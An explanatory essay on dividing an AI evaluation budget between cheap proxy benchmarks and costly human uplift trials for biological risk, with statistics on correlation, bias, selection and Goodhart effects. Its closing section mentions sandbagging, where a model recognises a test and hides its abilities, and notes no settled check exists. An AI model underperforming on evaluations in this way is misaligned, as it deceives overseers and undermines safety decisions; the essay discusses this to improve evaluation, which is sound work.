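# Dividing an evaluation budget between cheap proxy tests and expensive definitive studies

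## Proxy tests, definitive studies and the budget problem

Evaluators in many fields can choose between a cheap test that approximates their question and an expensive study that comes close to answering it. On a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other. Engineers choose between rough and detailed simulations of a wing, and drug developers choose between test-tube assays and clinical trials. Developers of AI models now face the same choice.

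Suppose a developer wants to know whether a newly trained model would help someone without laboratory experience build a virus. The developer can run a biology benchmark, a fixed set of questions with automatic grading, and get a score quickly. The alternative is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign novices to use AI or only the internet, give both groups a laboratory, and count who succeeds. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a biosecurity organisation, estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a well-powered trial (one large enough to detect the effect of interest) costs millions. Running a finished benchmark on another model costs a fraction of what the benchmark cost to build.

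The trial also takes time that the developer may not have. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran what it describes as the largest and longest in-person trial of this kind. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, half with only the internet and half with the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped to run the trial, it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, so a trial that starts when training ends cannot inform that release, whatever the budget.

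### Target, proxy and definitive study

The *target* is the quantity the evaluator wants to know. Here it is uplift, the amount by which an AI system improves what people can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already give, and measure it as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no help. The choice of unit matters because a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both two percentage points, but the ratios are 3 and 1.04.

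A *definitive study* is the expensive measurement that the evaluator treats as the reference for the target. Here it is a human uplift study. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such studies as measuring how access to an AI system changes people's performance relative to a control group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

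Active Site's trial counts as definitive only because no better study is available. Its participants, most of them science and engineering undergraduates, produced a virus that cannot replicate by itself and is simpler to build than influenza. Researchers who study misuse generally have to recruit stand-ins like these participants because they cannot recruit the attackers they worry about. They also have to limit their studies to a few routes to the harmful outcome, and one expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

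A *proxy* is a cheap measurement that the evaluator uses before or instead of the definitive study, and *fidelity* is how closely a measurement tracks the target. These ideas come from computational science. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) calls a model high-fidelity if it is as accurate as the task requires, and low-fidelity if it estimates the same output less accurately. For example, one simulation of turbulent air resolves every eddy, while another takes less computation and averages the eddies over time. Both compute the same flow, so an engineer has some physical reason to expect them to agree.

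A biology benchmark and a laboratory trial have no such common output, since the benchmark gives the share of questions a model answers correctly and the trial gives the number of people who finished a task. Peherstorfer and colleagues think many of their methods could extend to expert opinion and experimental data, but those methods were developed for models of a single system. With AI, the evidence that the proxy follows the target has to come from cases where someone has measured both. SecureBio, which defends benchmarks, concedes that the link between scores and potential for harm is poorly understood.

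A *candidate* is one of the things under evaluation, such as a model, a model paired with a particular route to a pathogen, or a molecule in a drug programme.

### How large the cost gap is

The *cost ratio*, k, is the cost of one proxy measurement divided by the cost of one definitive measurement. Based on SecureBio's figures, k appears to be small, but how small depends on which costs the evaluator counts.

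METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two well-known biology benchmarks. By these figures, LAB-Bench cost more to build than the trial cost to run. This is consistent with a grant record from the funder Open Philanthropy, which lists $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind LAB-Bench. The grant was for more than one benchmark, so it may overstate the cost of any single one. Even so, SecureBio's range of "tens to hundreds of thousands" does not hold for every benchmark.

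The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. In a survey of prices in April 2026, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) found that a full run of one system through one benchmark cost anywhere from less than a dollar to nearly $10,000. PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate machine-learning papers, was at the upper end, at about $9,500. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $490 for each pairing. None of these benchmarks is a biology test.

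The table works out k on several ways of counting, with the $1.9 million trial as one definitive measurement.

| What the proxy's cost includes | Cost per model | k |
|---|---|---|
| Running only, average agent benchmark | $490 | 0.0003 |
| Running only, PaperBench | $9,500 | 0.005 |
| Building for $0.4 million, spread over 20 models | $20,000 | 0.01 |
| Building for $0.4 million, spread over 4 models | $100,000 | 0.05 |
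| Building for $2.9 million, spread over 4 models | $725,000 | 0.4 |

The top rows of the table apply to a developer who uses somebody else's benchmark, and the bottom rows to a foundation deciding whether to pay for a new benchmark or a new trial. The sooner models outgrow a new benchmark, the less the foundation gets for its money. METR argues that if much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models do not yet beat experts, and models beat them within months, the annual costs of benchmarks and trials come closer together.

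The trial's $1.9 million bought one estimate of the effect of mid-2025 AI on novices and no separate estimate for any single model, because participants in the AI group could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the cost was fixed, and METR considers it straightforward to give participants another model, but measuring that model separately would require participants who use only that model. A finished trial also provides little direct evidence about next year's model, because a new comparison requires a new group of participants, as one of the researchers told Paskov and colleagues.

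This difference in repeatability probably explains more of current practice than the building costs do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed developers' published model reports and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It called benchmarks the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies.

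### Variance, error and correlation

Suppose a trial puts 76 novices in each group and about 6% of them succeed, as roughly happened at Active Site. Another 76 people from the same population would give a somewhat different count. *Variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance of the results from their mean. When an evaluator averages m independent measurements, the variance of the average is the variance of a single measurement divided by m. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate. Here the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, close to half of the 6% being measured. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people.

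The definitive study also has error, which is large in this case. Active Site estimates the uplift for the average novice at between 0.69 and 2.4 times the success of the internet-only group. That range is too wide for an evaluator who needs to tell a slight hindrance from a doubling. It is still quite informative for one who worries only about a fivefold gain, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give when they discuss how large a trial should be.

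Besides having variance, a proxy measurement can differ from the target in the same direction every time. This systematic difference is the *proxy bias*. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For example, a trial with no bias and a standard error of 5 points has a mean squared error of 25, while a benchmark-based estimate with a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points has a mean squared error of 101. Using ten times as many benchmark questions would lower the 101 only to 100.1, because more proxy data reduces the variance but not the bias.

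*Correlation* describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0 a straight line doesn't help predict one measurement from the other. Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and target over a stated population, such as all the models released in a given year. Its square is the share of the target's variance that a straight-line prediction from the proxy accounts for, so a ρ of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

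The correlation ρ is easy to confuse with its square, the share of variance explained. Vaccaro and colleagues propose tests for whether a safe laboratory task can stand in for a dangerous one. In the main text, they give the example of requiring predictions to explain more than 25% of the variance on similar tasks, which for a single proxy means a ρ above 0.5. In the appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variance, so a proxy could easily meet this threshold and still fall short of the one in the main text.

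Constant shifts also don't affect correlation. If a benchmark overstates every model's score by exactly 20 points, ρ is still 1. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the correlation and the bias.

### Three jobs for a proxy

Peherstorfer and colleagues classify methods for combining cheap and expensive models as fusion, filtering or adaptation. These classes correspond loosely to three ways an evaluator may want to use a proxy.

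The first job is to estimate one number more precisely. Fusion does this by combining a few definitive measurements, which keep the estimate unbiased, with many proxy measurements, which reduce its variance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more ambitious variant that takes no new definitive measurements. It uses past human studies to fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, then applies the regression to each new model. The idea is attractive, but there is very little data for estimating the weights of several benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, of which only five report an uplift ratio, and those five differ in task and scoring.

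Evaluators can also use a proxy to screen many candidates and pay for a definitive study only when the proxy score warrants one. Vaccaro and colleagues would also use their regression this way, keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set threshold. In biosecurity, evaluators use the filter mostly to rule out risks. If a model performs badly even though testers did their best to draw out its abilities, they gain confidence that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is much worse than wrongly flagging a safe one, so evaluators using a filter for this purpose have to accept many false alarms.

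When the goal is to guide a search, the evaluator wants to find the best or worst case among more candidates than anyone could test, such as the most effective molecule, or the combination of model, tools and route to a pathogen that would help a novice most. An adaptive approach suits this job because each expensive result corrects the cheap model, which the evaluator can then use to choose where to measure next. A human trial can cover only a few routes, so choosing them amounts to a search, whether or not anyone treats it as one.

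A proxy that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. A benchmark that scores every model 20 points too high still ranks the models perfectly, which is all that a search for the most capable one requires. But if the evaluator compares its raw scores with a fixed danger threshold, safe models will repeatedly be sent for definitive studies. Testing a few models with both the proxy and the definitive study would reveal the offset, and the evaluator could then subtract it.

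Suppose there are a hundred routes to some harmful outcome. With the model's help, 5% of novices succeed on each of 99 routes, and 60% succeed on the last. A proxy that estimates 5% for every route is only about half a percentage point below the true average, but it is useless for assessing the worst route, where it is 55 points too low.

A proxy test that ranks models well can still mislead. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computation needed to run one large language-model benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same order of models, which makes the short version a good first filter for the full one. But they judged the short version against the full benchmark, and agreement between the two is no evidence that either predicts what people do at a laboratory bench.

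A proxy test can also stop being useful for a purpose it once served well. METR notes that until recently, developers could cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks as part of the case for ruling out risk. Models now outscore experts on most of those benchmarks, so that evidence is no longer available. High scores don't establish that a model is dangerous either, which is why trials are now used to assess the risk.

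### What decides the split

The share of the budget that each kind of measurement should get depends on the cost ratio k, the correlation ρ and the proxy bias. A low k allows many proxy measurements, and a high ρ makes each of them informative. Both are needed, because a nearly free test adds nothing if it is unrelated to the target, and a closely correlated test saves little if it costs almost as much as the definitive study. For estimating an average, Peherstorfer and colleagues give an exact formula for the best split in terms of correlations and costs.

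How many definitive measurements a proxy test needs depends on whether its bias is constant. If it is, a modest number will correct it. If the bias varies between candidates, a correction learned on some may be wrong for others, and the evaluator has to spend more on definitive measurements where the decision depends on them. The evaluator cannot tell from proxy scores alone whether the bias is constant, so some of the budget has to go to measuring the same candidates with both the proxy and the definitive study.

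## Correlation between proxy and target, and how to measure it

An evaluator can estimate ρ, the correlation between proxy and target, by measuring the same candidates with both the proxy and the definitive study and correlating the paired results. The estimate applies only to the population those candidates came from. A biology benchmark may separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one and still be useless for choosing between two models released in the same month. A figure for "the correlation between the benchmark and uplift" therefore means little without a description of the models it covers.

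*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), which addresses the same issue in drug research, defines *predictive validity* as how closely a cheap test would rank a population of candidates in the same order as a more definitive measure, given very large samples. It expresses this as a Pearson correlation and distinguishes it from *reliability*, the consistency of repeated measurements. For example, a benchmark can give nearly the same score on every run and still be unrelated to uplift.

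Scannell and Bosley also point out that drug developers check nearly every decision against the next stage of testing, and rarely against the final outcome. A laboratory screen can match animal test results closely and still be a poor predictor of which drugs regulators will approve.

### Items, models and participants

An evaluator can measure the correlation between proxy and target across test items, models or people, and a high correlation across one does not imply a high correlation across another.

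A correlation across items holds the model fixed and shows whether the tasks that go badly in the cheap test also go badly in the expensive one, so both tests must use the same tasks. Comparisons of automatic graders with human graders often use this kind of correlation. Bean, Payne and colleagues also compared results across items in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and one of three language models to consult, then repeated the exercise with a language model playing the patient. For people using GPT-4o, the regression slope of human accuracy on simulated accuracy was 0.33 ± 0.25 when the task was to choose a course of action. Predicted human accuracy was therefore about 33 percentage points higher for a scenario that the simulated patients always got right than for one they always got wrong. When the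 task was to name the medical condition, the slopes for all three models were close to zero or slightly negative.

A correlation across participants shows which people do better, but not whether better models help people more. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot in which 42 people forecast real events with help from one of four models. Cognitive ability, which Ming calls the human analogue of a benchmark score, barely correlated with forecasting error (−0.10), while skill at taking other people's perspective correlated somewhat more (−0.32). These correlations cannot support the title's conclusion about model benchmarks, because they compare people rather than models. With only four models, the pilot could hardly have tested that conclusion.

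A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the correlation across models, where each model is one data point. A benchmark and an uplift study share no participants and usually no items, since a multiple-choice question about virology has no counterpart among the steps at a laboratory bench. They have only the model in common, so thousands of benchmark questions and a hundred novices yield one pair of scores. Active Site's trial doesn't supply even one clean pair, because its AI group could use several models. The paper on that trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports a gap between benchmark performance and usefulness to novices, but a gap in level is compatible with any correlation.

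Bean and colleagues found a partial way around this. They picked 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. This gave them a benchmark score and a human result for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases the benchmark score was above 80% while human accuracy was below 20%. This is useful evidence that exam questions don't show where patients will go wrong. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model with a higher MedQA score helps patients more, because the 30 combinations include only three models.

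In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Expert graders also marked what the models produced alone on analysis and writing tasks. The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points, on a scale from 0 to 7, for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The grades of people using the models stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had, because people improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse. Across these 13 models, a model's grade when working alone would have been close to useless as a proxy for the quality of assisted work.

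A proxy that rises with each model generation could track time saved even if it fails to track quality, since Merali found that people finished tasks about 8% faster for each year of model progress. But that trend may partly reflect having any AI at all, because Merali's regression places people without AI at the November 2022 starting point. The flat trend in quality is also uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each model had only about 40 users, so the study could have missed a modest upward trend.

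### How many pairs are enough

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. The evaluator converts the observed correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) when there are n independent pairs. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval for ρ.

Suppose an evaluator has ten models with both a benchmark score and an uplift result, and observes a correlation of 0.8. Fisher's z is then 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38, so its 95% confidence limits are 0.36 and 1.84, which convert back to correlations of 0.34 and 0.95. The benchmark might account for anywhere from 12% to 90% of the variance in uplift, so an evaluator who splits a budget as though ρ were exactly 0.8 is mostly guessing.

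Ten pairs is also more than anyone has published for biological uplift. None of the public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list reports separate uplift ratios for more than three models. With three pairs, n − 3 is zero, so Fisher's formula gives no interval. Vaccaro and colleagues propose regressing uplift on several benchmark scores, but that regression would fit three points perfectly, whatever the benchmarks measured.

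A correlation can be based on few pairs of scores even when the study's other numbers are large. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared 160 benchmarks with the judgments of more than 2,000 people on over 13,000 conversations. They found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preferences and suggested that benchmarks could predict those preferences surprisingly reliably. But they calculated each correlation from only four models, which came from one family and differed mainly in size. With four pairs of normally distributed scores and no true relationship, the observed correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so one unrelated benchmark in ten would show a correlation above 0.8.

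Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for their whole table of correlations, and they interpret them as a general ability plus some subtler patterns. With only four models, there can be at most three dimensions, regardless of the number of benchmarks, because once the average is subtracted from a benchmark's four scores, any three of them determine the fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues do warn against over-interpreting their predictions from so few models.

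*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks with seven models, which suggested that models doing well on one tended to do badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Fisher's interval for the seven models, which is only approximate for rank correlations, runs from −0.94 to 0.22, so the later figure is not surprising. *UXBench* (2026), which measures whether models' critiques of user interfaces lead to better interfaces, compares automated scores with expert ratings over eight models and sensibly treats close rankings as suggestive.

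Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Two versions of one model, for example, share most of their training, so the second adds little. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They computed their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, instead of single models, and measuring how much the correlations varied. An evaluator with ten uplift results from two developers should do something similar and expect an interval wider than Fisher's.

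The table shows Fisher's interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 at the number of models in each of these studies. The 0.8 is for illustration and is not what the studies found.

| Models | Where this number occurs | 95% interval around 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Most models with separate ratios in one study listed by Vaccaro and colleagues | none |
| 4 | Schaeffer and colleagues | −0.70 to 0.996 |
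| 8 | *UXBench* | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 10 | The example above | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 13 | Merali | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| 53 | Desai and colleagues, if all models were independent | 0.68 to 0.88 |

Even the last row may be too imprecise for some decisions. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues note in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that confidently distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes hundreds of samples. They calculate that a difference of this size could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering human trials.

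### Similar candidates lower the correlation

Suppose ρ is 0.9 across all language models ever released. A developer deciding about a new frontier model cares about a much narrower group, whose benchmark scores may have only 30% of the full spread. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

ρ(narrow) = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²),

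where u is the standard deviation of proxy scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full population. With ρ = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the result is 0.53. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

The loss comes from the narrower spread of benchmark scores. In the full population, the benchmark accounts for 81 of every 100 units of variance in the target, and the other 19 are scatter. Reducing the spread of benchmark scores to 30% of its original value cuts the 81 units to 7.3, because variance is proportional to the square of the spread. The 19 units of scatter remain, so the benchmark now accounts for 7.3 of 26.3 units, or 28%. Its typical error in predicting uplift is the same as before, but that error matters more because the models now differ less.

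Adding weak models to the sample can raise a correlation in the same way. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The correlation would probably be lower among only the latest models from the leading developers.

Drug developers have a worse version of this problem. Scannell and colleagues point out that only a tiny fraction of candidate drugs are ever tested in people, and that these have all passed the earlier tests. Rejected candidates never get a human result, so researchers can rarely measure the correlation over a representative sample. An AI developer who pays for uplift studies only when benchmark scores are high will end up with a similarly unrepresentative sample. Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation in the full population, but the estimate then assumes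 that the relationship is linear in the range where nobody has taken measurements. A few uplift results on older or weaker models would test that assumption. Few developers would want to pay for them, probably because the results would be of little use for the release decision.

### Noise in the definitive study

Error in the definitive study lowers the observed correlation as well. Reliability can be expressed as the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from real differences between candidates, with the rest being noise. The observed correlation is then roughly

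observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of definitive study).

If the benchmark is perfectly reliable, the definitive study has a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation is 0.8, the evaluator will observe a correlation of about 0.57. Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*. A reliability of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic for an uplift study. In Active Site's trial, the standard error of a group's success rate was 2.7 percentage points. If the true success rates also had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across models, half the variance between trial results would be noise.

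Repeated trials suggest how large this noise is. For drafting bioweapons acquisition plans, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the report that accompanied the model, and 1.5 for the same model and kind of task from Anthropic's next report. Differences in method may explain some of the change. Still, a gap of 0.6 makes such ratios hard to use as the reference for a benchmark, because the later report's ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, 1.7 and 2.5, differ by only 0.8.

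Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives another example, a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam, the AI developer's own model, or a competing model, Kimi K3. Their plans were scored on a rubric with 14 indicators. Citing the small sample and a significant outlier, Reflection concludes only that neither model offers material uplift. A noisy comparison between two models can't establish even that by itself, since both could have helped. Such a trial is a very weak reference point for judging a benchmark.

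An evaluator who knows the reliability can correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. Here, 0.57 divided by the square root of 0.5 gives back 0.8. This correction is appropriate for estimating how well the benchmark tracks uplift itself, but it widens the interval by the same factor, and if the reliability is uncertain it can produce impossible correlations above 1. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.57 has an interval from −0.10 to 0.88, so an evaluator with a very good benchmark and ten trials of respectable size could still be unable to rule out that the benchmark is worthless.

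To measure ρ, it is better to spread participants over many models than to measure a few models well. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and groups of 100 participants give a reliability of 0.8. With 400 participants split among four models, the observed correlation would be about 0.72, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.99. Splitting them among 20 models lowers the reliability to 0.44 and the observed correlation to 0.53, but the interval narrows to 0.12 to 0.79, which excludes zero. However, groups of 20 provide very little information about any single model, so a developer who needs to evaluate one new release will want fewer models with more participants each.

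### General capability as a common cause

Newer language models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on two tests with no direct connection will both rise over time and will correlate across models for that reason alone. If a virology benchmark and novice uplift each correlate at 0.9 with general capability, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other even if nothing specific to virology links them.

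Benchmarks behave roughly like this. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. One social bias test, scored by accuracy, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias tests. They also found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. An uplift study doesn't share a benchmark's design, so correlations among benchmarks probably overestimate ρ.

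The correlation also depends on the choice of score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models look for unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation with MMLU was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe cases that a model correctly clears.

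To check for this, an evaluator first needs a measure of general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) derives one from a table of models' scores on many general benchmarks by finding the single dimension along which the models vary most. The evaluator can then compute a *partial correlation*, the correlation between benchmark and uplift that remains after removing what general capability predicts about each. If x is the benchmark, y is uplift and g is general capability, the formula is

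r(xy, given g) = (r(xy) − r(xg) r(yg)) / √((1 − r(xg)²)(1 − r(yg)²)).

If a benchmark and uplift each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, an observed correlation of 0.85 between them falls to 0.21 after controlling for general capability. This check is easy to compute, but with ten models the 95% interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.53 to 0.77, which is too wide to learn much from.

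Regression serves the same purpose when there are several controls and more models. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses data from 41 models to test whether models' cooperative behaviour predicts how well teams of them perform, controlling for three general benchmarks. The study leaves out a fourth benchmark, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of one of the three.

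An evaluator can also compare only models of the same generation, which removes most of the trend over time. One generation rarely has enough models, but the evaluator can pool several by subtracting each generation's average from both the benchmark scores and the uplift results, then correlating what is left. Models within a generation are more alike, so range restriction will lower the correlation even when the benchmark is good. A low correlation within generations is therefore weaker evidence against a benchmark than a high one is in its favour.

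A correlation that comes entirely from general capability can still be useful. If a developer only needs a rough estimate of the uplift from the next generation of models, a virology benchmark that tracks general capability may predict it well enough, though a general benchmark that someone else has already paid for would work as well. The prediction fails when a model's specific knowledge is much weaker or stronger than its general capability suggests. For example, a developer who removes virology papers from the training data may get a model that matches its rivals in general capability but is much less helpful to someone trying to build a virus. Only a proxy that correlates with uplift even among models of equal general capability would show the difference.

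## Proxy bias: constant, varying and caused by selection

The harm from proxy bias depends on whether the bias is the same for every candidate and on how the evaluator uses the scores.

### Constant offsets

A constant offset doesn't change the ranking of models, but it shifts every score relative to a fixed danger threshold. Scores that are too high lead to unnecessary studies. It is worse to clear a dangerous model because its score is too low. Suppose a proxy scores every model 10 points too low, and the evaluator treats any model above 50 as dangerous. Three models with true values of 45, 55 and 58 score 35, 45 and 48, so the evaluator clears all three, including the two whose true values are above 50.

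A few paired measurements are enough to correct the offset. If each definitive result has a standard error of 2.7 points, as in Active Site's trial, and the proxy's noise is negligible, one pair gives the offset with a standard error of 2.7 points, and averaging four pairs reduces that to 1.35 points.

A benchmark and a laboratory trial have no common scale, so the equivalent of a constant offset is a fixed linear conversion from score to uplift. The evaluator then needs models with well-spread scores to estimate the slope as well as the offset. The relationship may also be nonlinear. SecureBio points out that benchmark scores tend to rise predictably, while practical usefulness can jump once models pass some threshold, as happened with coding agents. It doubts that anyone can predict where that threshold is in biology. A line fitted to models below the threshold would underestimate the uplift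 from models above it.

### Bias that varies between candidates

Now suppose that each model's proxy score equals its target value plus a bias of its own, and that the biases are unrelated to the target values. The variance of the proxy is then the target variance plus the bias variance, while the covariance of proxy and target is just the target variance. It follows that

ρ² = target variance / (target variance + bias variance).

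If the target values and the biases both have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ² is 0.5 and ρ is 0.71. Bias that varies independently is therefore equivalent to imperfect correlation. By the same formula, a reported ρ of 0.8 means that the standard deviation of the biases is 0.75 times as large as the target's, and a ρ of 0.5 means that it is 1.7 times as large.

Independent biases partly cancel when the evaluator averages over models. If their standard deviation is 10 points, they add an error of 2 points to the average of 25 models, but the error for any single model is still 10. An evaluator who wants to know how much current models help novices on average can therefore tolerate far more of this bias than a developer deciding about one release.

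Averaging over a group of models doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose all models trained in some new way share one bias, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each model also has an independent bias of the same size. The typical error is 7.1 points for one model and 5.1 for the average of 25, and adding more models from the group can't bring it below 5. Calibrating on older models doesn't correct the shared bias, because the older models don't have it. A close fit among them will make the evaluator more confident without reducing this error.

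The calibration of a proxy went out of date in this way in advanced colorectal cancer. Cancer researchers often judge a drug by *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, because measuring overall survival takes longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 10 trials in which a treatment's effect on progression-free survival accounted for 98% of the variance in its effect on overall survival. At that time, patients whose cancer progressed had only one family of drugs to turn to. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%, and the 95% intervals of the two estimates don't overlap. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because other effective treatments became available, which can extend a patient's life after the proxy has been recorded.

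### Selecting on the proxy

Biases that average zero over all candidates don't average zero among the candidates an evaluator picks for their scores. A model is more likely to score very high if its bias happens to be positive, so the top scorers are on average worse than they look. If proxy and target are both standardized, meaning measured in standard deviations from their averages, and a straight line describes their relationship, then

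expected target = ρ × proxy score.

With a ρ of 0.5, models that score two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy will average only one above it on the target. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose the average model scores 50 in the earlier example, where target values and biases both had a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that scores 80 then has an expected target value of 65, so on average half of its 30-point lead comes from bias.

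The gap between the winner's proxy score and its expected target value grows with the number of candidates. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 candidates scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 scores 2.51, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. With a ρ of 0.5, their expected target values are 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62. Testing more candidates still finds better ones, but the growing gap is a problem here and in any search that keeps following the highest proxy score.

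Low scores matter more for safety decisions, and they mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. With the same numbers as before, that version scores about 28 on average, but its expected target value is about 39. It is probably safer than the typical version, but the expected difference is only half as large as the difference in scores. A developer who clears models that score below 35 would often clear this one by mistake.

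An evaluator who knows ρ can correct for selection by multiplying standardized scores by it, but ρ is hard to know. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 0.95, so a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy could have an expected target value between 0.7 and 1.9 standard deviations above average. Repeating the cheap test on the selected model won't resolve this uncertainty, because its bias will be the same the second time.

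### When developers optimize for the proxy

Selection doesn't change the candidates, but training a model to do well on a benchmark changes the model, so the correlation among earlier models may not hold for it. Teaching the model virology raises both its score and its usefulness to a novice, while teaching it to spot the likely answer in a multiple-choice question raises only the score. We can't tell from a high ρ among earlier models which of these a developer will find easier.

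If all developers inflated their scores equally, the bias would be constant and the ranking would not change. They are more likely to inflate them by different amounts, which increases the variance of the bias. If the target has a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the standard deviation of the bias from 5 to 15 points lowers ρ from 0.89 to 0.55.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to influence it. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can bring restrictions or delay. SecureBio says it is easy to imagine a company suppressing a model's performance on such a test while the underlying capability continues to grow, though it cites no case of this. The incentive is still a good reason not to let a developer's release depend entirely on a test the developer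 runs itself.

### The direction of bias in AI evaluations

The common biases in AI evaluations push scores in known directions, even when their size is unknown. Weak *elicitation*, meaning that testers do too little to draw out a model's abilities, lowers scores. According to SecureBio, web search, further training on specialist data and better prompts can change performance substantially, and a motivated user with time will probably get more out of a model than a standard test does. *Sandbagging*, in which a model recognises a test and hides what it can do, also lowers scores. Leaked answers raise scores, because a model that saw the questions in training can recall the answers without having the ability being tested.

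| Cause | Effect on score | Models most affected | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Lower | Those that gain most from tools or further training | Better tools, prompts and specialist training |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lower | Those able to recognise a test, or whose developer benefits from a low score | No settled method |
| Leaked answers | Higher | Those trained after the questions became public | Private questions, and marker text that helps developers exclude the test from training data |
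| Skill at the test format | Higher | Those whose developers trained on similar tests | Realistic tasks based on real laboratory obstacles |

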